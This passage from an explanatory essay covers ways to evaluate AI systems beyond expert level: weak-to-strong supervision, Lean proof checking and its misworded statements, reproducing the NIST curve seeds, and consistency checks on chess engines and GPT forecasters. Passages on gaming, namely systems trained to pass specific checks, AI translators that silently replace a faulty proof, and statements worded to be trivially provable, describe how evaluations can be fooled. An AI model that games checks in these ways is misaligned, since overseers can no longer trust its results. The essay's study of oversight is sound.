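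A limited number of verified answers can be enough to choose among supervisors. Li and Cai proved that the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on how complex the student is. Their proofs cover only a simple class of learning methods, which excludes ordinary training of a whole language model. Still, they support using scarce expert time or biopsy results to check some cases instead of inferring a supervisor's value from agreement.

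### How far the analogy holds

In all these experiments, people already had the answers that set the ceiling. Burns and colleagues accept that no such answers will exist for tasks beyond human ability, and say they used them only for research and evaluation. They checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which could have favoured methods that happened to suit those tasks. To guard against this, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

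Small models also make different mistakes from human experts. A small model may fail on a long sentence that any adult would understand, while a radiologist's mistakes come from training and habit. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking whether the results hold when young schoolchildren supervise the strongest models. Bowman and colleagues had already used human supervisors, but they tested what people could achieve in conversation with a model, not what a model would learn from people's labels.

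Another objection is that the student's pretraining text probably covered many of these tasks. It contained human answers to similar science questions, for instance, so the weak labels may only have brought out what the student had already learned from human writing. Knowledge that no human has could be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues agree that this could make their results too optimistic, and they tested it with image networks pretrained on unlabeled photographs. The supervisor, an old network called AlexNet, was right on 56.6% of ImageNet photographs. One student reached 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7%, and a larger one reached 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%.

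Weak supervision can therefore bring out abilities that a model did not get from human answers. The test does not measure superhuman knowledge, though, because people chose the categories and labelled the photographs. The score is also a poor way to compare students with different ceilings. The larger student was more accurate but recovered only 42% of its gap, compared with 58% for the smaller one.

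Burns and colleagues present their method as a way to remove one major difference between current experiments and the supervision of superhuman systems, and they expect others to improve it. Cotra argues that if a method works for supervisors at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason for it to fail just as models pass the best humans. This is plausible for a small step beyond experts but less convincing for a large one, given how poorly the chess students did when their supervisors were far behind.

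For systems that are already better than everyone, Cotra suggests giving both experts and non-experts the best available AI assistance and having each group train a model. If the assistance makes up for the non-experts' lack of knowledge, the two models should behave alike, but they would also do so if the assistance misled both groups in the same way. Cotra also suggests comparing a model trained on people's judgements with one trained on what later happened, such as which shares rose over the following year.

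That comparison allows real experts to serve as the weak supervisor. A developer could train one copy of a model on radiologists' labels and another on biopsy and follow-up results, then test both copies and the radiologists on new patients whose results are known. If the radiologists were right on 90% of cases, the first copy on 93% and the second on 96%, the first copy would have surpassed the radiologists and recovered half the gap between them and the second copy. The test would be limited to cases with reliable outcomes, but the labels would contain real radiologists' mistakes.

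## Proofs and consistency checks that need no expert answer

In the experiments with weaker supervisors, somebody always had the correct answers. Some questions need no answer key, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Suppose a system claims that a 600-digit number is not prime and names a 300-digit factor. Anyone with a computer can check this immediately by division, regardless of what experts believed about the number or how the system found the factor.

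### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematicians can make a proof checkable in a similar way by spelling out every step for a computer. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory check one, but there are so many steps that mathematicians use software, most often a program called Lean.

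Lean separates the statement of a theorem from its proof, and the author writes both in a formal language. Authors can draw on mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and results it has already accepted. It therefore rejects a proof with a gap that a tired referee might miss.

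Formal proofs used to take too much labour to serve as a routine test. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI now translates proofs into formal language. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

A proof checker can therefore grade work that no expert has done before. In 1991, Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and implies that extreme focusing never lasts long. Mathematicians had proved it only in two dimensions. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and had a Lean version the next day, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). Lean's kernel could check the proof even though no expert had one to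 compare it with.

In another result from the same announcement, OpenAI's system disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size. Lean verified the proof. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that researchers had generally accepted the hypothesis and that hundreds of papers assume it. A panel of complexity theorists asked a month earlier would probably have marked "false" as the wrong answer.

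Of the three imagined systems, the improver gets full credit for such a proof. The imitator gets credit for proving theorems that experts can already prove, but not for repeating beliefs that experts cannot prove. The arbitrary deviator does badly because a random change to a proof nearly always breaks it. When a system fails to prove a statement, the system may be weak, or the statement may be false or very hard to prove, so evaluators learn much more from a success than from a failure.

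A checked proof also doesn't mean people understand the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement" (*Validating a Lean Proof*, The Lean Language Reference). People have to judge that by reading the statement and the definitions behind it.

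The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a simple example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Writing this in Lean for all "natural numbers" is a mistake, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false, so no proof of it will ever pass the kernel.

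A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misworded Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced "the two primes add up to the target" with a condition that relies on subtraction. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the new condition for every even target from 6 upwards. Six separate kernels accepted the proof, although 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis examined.

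Two lines of code are easy to read, but a modern theorem may depend on thousands. Another company, Axiom, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, which makes sense because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the statement false.

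The formal statement is sometimes not the theorem the paper advertises. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of those cases does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but an evaluator who counted every paper with Lean code as a verified theorem would have been wrong in about 13% of cases.

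A valid Lean proof does not show that the written proof is correct, because an AI system that translates a faulty argument into Lean may repair it or replace it with a different one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but the mismatch matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether the system's written reasoning is sound.

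Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This rules out a translator that is always faithful, but people can still settle what a particular statement means. It is safest for people to write and check the formal statement before the system starts work, so that the system can't choose a convenient version. They need to understand the question, but unlike in agreement scoring, they don't need to know the answer.

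Lean itself can also have bugs, and in 2026 its developers fixed one that affected the soundness of its kernel. The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead and recommends stricter checks for them. Checking a proof with several kernels makes an undetected bug less likely to matter, but it doesn't catch a misworded statement, as in the Goldbach example.

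### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Some answers outside pure mathematics are just as easy to check. If a system claims to know how somebody produced a number, anyone can follow the steps it describes and see whether they get the same number.

ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures, uses mathematical curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Each curve depends on a 20-byte "seed". The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected it had picked them to create a hidden weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes the best story about their origin, a recollection that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had scrambled a message "along the lines of 'Give Bob and Jerry a raise'". People searched for the phrase, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty in 2023.

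*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the phrase. Claude found a different origin in under half an hour. Leaving out the phrase may have helped by not steering the search, though one attempt can't establish that.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains how to reproduce the published seeds. A program starts an ordinary random number generator from the current time in seconds, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejects each candidate that does not give a valid curve. If the clock reads 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed for P-256, one of the standard curves. Valsorda wrote a separate program to check the claim. Six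 starting times produce ten published seeds for curves over prime fields.

Coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so 10,000 candidates for each starting second make about 630 billion candidates. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance that any candidate matches a particular seed by luck is below 1 in 10³⁶.

The recipe gives about twice as many valid seeds as were published, and nobody has found a good reason why the others are missing. The gap still leaves little room for a hidden weakness. Valsorda estimates that even an agency free to choose the time and skip some candidates would have had about 30 bits of freedom, or a billion options, while the best-known proposed attack needed 70 bits.

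An evaluator who used the recollection as the reference standard would have marked Claude's answer wrong and given full marks to an imitator that kept guessing phrases. Running the recipe reverses both marks. It also catches a system that departs from the recollection arbitrarily, because a randomly chosen generator and time would produce none of the published seeds.

### What a contradiction proves

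A radiologist's diagnosis doesn't come with a formal proof or a procedure to run. Evaluators can still ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent, as some participants in Bowman and colleagues' study did with their chat assistant.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the inputs, y₁, …, yₙ the unknown true answers, and f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) the system's answers. The evaluator picks a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers such that, whenever P holds for the inputs, Q must hold for the true answers. The system is consistent if its own answers always obey the same rule:

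P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

A football team can't win the World Cup without getting past the group stage. If a system gives a team a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong. To spot this, the evaluator needs to know how the tournament works but nothing about the team. The evaluator can't tell from the contradiction alone which forecast is wrong, and both may be.

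The number of contradictions also limits how accurate the system can be. Suppose a radiology system reads every scan twice, the second time in a slightly brighter copy that leaves the diagnosis unchanged. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two conflicting answers is right. If the system contradicts itself on a share v of the pairs:

accuracy ≤ 1 − v / 2

If a system contradicts itself on 10% of pairs, at least one reading in each of those pairs is wrong, so it can be right on at most 95% of readings. If two numerical answers should be equal but differ by d, at least one is off by d/2 or more. Neither calculation uses an expert's label. Both give only a minimum for the error, so a system with no contradictions could still have any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

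### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player. Game results establish its strength (its Elo rating) but can hide a rare bad evaluation. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a certain win. The researchers used four rules that an amateur can verify:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
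- Playing the engine's own recommended move should hardly change the evaluation either.
- Swapping the two players' positions, with everything else equivalent, should make no difference to the player whose turn it is.
- Rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference if there are no pawns and no possibility of castling.

The tests on rotated and reflected boards used randomly generated positions, and the other tests used positions from a database of games. The table gives the share of positions in which the evaluation changed by more than each amount listed.

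| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped players | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela was usually consistent, but for about 1,200 of the 200,000 boards (0.6%), at least one evaluation was off by more than 0.125. The rate was higher for rotated boards, but those positions were artificial, and the researchers kept the largest difference among several versions of each board. The higher rate therefore does not necessarily mean that Leela handles rotation worst.

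Some failures would have lost games. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. No grandmaster was needed to see that something was wrong, but it took chess analysis to establish that the mistake was the recommendation and not the later evaluation.

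Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The decline was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If it continued at those rates, reducing failures a hundredfold would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare failures. For the rotated boards, the researchers tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that cause the largest contradictions. At the same search depth, it found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. It found fewer small differences because it selects for large ones. A low failure rate on randomly chosen cases is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand opponents who look for its weaknesses, as KataGo's defeats also suggest.

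The researchers also found contradictions in Stockfish, another superhuman engine. They concluded that an engine that is stronger by the usual measures is not necessarily more consistent, so these checks are better for finding mistakes than for ranking engines.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

Consistency checks are especially convenient for forecasting, because an evaluator can run them long before the events happen. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events years ahead and applied four rules. The probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to 100%. Rewording a question must not change the answer. A forecast of the men's 100-metre record must not get slower with time. Finally, the probabilities of two events must satisfy Bayes' rule:

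P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

Both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite questions | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

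Both models are long out of date, so the rates are of historical interest. Randomness in the models' output explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on reworded questions.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that checks based on complex rules such as Bayes' rule could keep exposing mistakes as models improve, since GPT-4 did little better than its predecessor on Bayes' rule. But the scoring partly explains this result. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, while the probabilities given to two opposite questions must add up to a total that is off from 1 by 0.2.

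The same method works for decisions with unobserved outcomes, such as refusing bail. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and altered versions with more or fewer crimes, or more or less serious ones. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. An evaluator can tell that these decisions are inconsistent without knowing which suspects deserved bail. The low rate is poor evidence of good judgement, because a rule that refused everybody would never fail this check.

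Another test used a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact seldom changed its prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. A person had checked that the new wording kept the meaning. This check is essential because a different answer may be correct if a paraphrase changes the question.

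### Does consistency predict accuracy?

A forecaster that contradicts itself can always do better by removing the contradiction. Suppose it gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, for a total of 120%. Subtracting 10 points from each gives 60% and 40%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, squares the difference between each forecast and the result, which is 1 if the forecast outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. If the event happens, the correction lowers the sum of the two squared errors from 0.34 to 0.32. If the event does not happen, the sum falls from 0.74 to 0.72.

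The correction reduces the error whether or not the event happens, but only by half the square of the excess, here 0.2² / 2 = 0.02. Knowledge of the subject can matter far more. Suppose a forecaster gives events that happen 90% of the time a 90% chance of happening and a 20% chance of not happening. These forecasts contradict each other, but their average total error is only 0.19. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything obeys the rules for opposite questions, reworded questions and Bayes' rule, but has an error of 0.50.

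Consistency may still correlate with accuracy across real models, because general ability should improve both. GPT-4 was clearly more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on three of the four rules, but two models are too few to establish a correlation, and this experiment did not score their forecasts against what happened. An evaluator could test the connection by recording many models' contradictions when they make their forecasts and comparing them with the models' errors after the events.

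Any such connection would weaken if developers trained their systems to pass the checks. Fluri and colleagues tried a simple version of this by telling GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions, but they rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and did not fall on Bayes' rule checks. Doing better on one check did not make the model more consistent overall. Evaluators should keep some checks secret so that developers can't prepare a system for all of them.

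Consistency checks need extra care when forecasts can affect their own outcome. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The answers to two related questions can then depend on which forecast people hear, so an apparent contradiction may not be a mistake.

### Systems that are consistent but wrong

Consistency checks only partly distinguish the three imagined systems. Suppose each system reads every scan and a brighter copy of it, and the radiologists give the same answer to both. If the arbitrary deviator flips 11.6% of the radiologists' answers, choosing independently for each reading, it contradicts itself on 2 × 0.116 × 0.884, or about 20.5%, of the pairs. Its accuracy can therefore be no higher than 89.7%. If the radiologists are right on 90% of scans, its actual accuracy is 80.7%, so the check detects the deviator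 but greatly understates its error rate.

The imitator passes the check as long as the radiologists' mistakes are consistent. If they always dismiss a certain faint shadow, the imitator dismisses it in both copies. An improver that recognises the shadow as a tumour in both copies also passes, so the check can't be used to show that it is better.

The check is more useful if the radiologists contradict themselves. Suppose they call a scan "harmless" and its brighter copy "tumour", while the improver answers "tumour" for both. Scoring by expert agreement marks one of the improver's answers wrong, whichever diagnosis is correct. But one of the radiologists' labels must be wrong, so the penalty isn't evidence against the improver. An imitator that reproduces both labels gets a perfect agreement score despite being wrong about one image.

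The check would miss an arbitrary deviator that drew one random number for each patient and used it for both copies of the scan. This deviator would flip both answers or neither, so it would never contradict itself, though it would be right just as rarely as the earlier one. The check would also miss a system that answered "no tumour" for every scan, as would every other check that compares a scan with an altered copy of itself.
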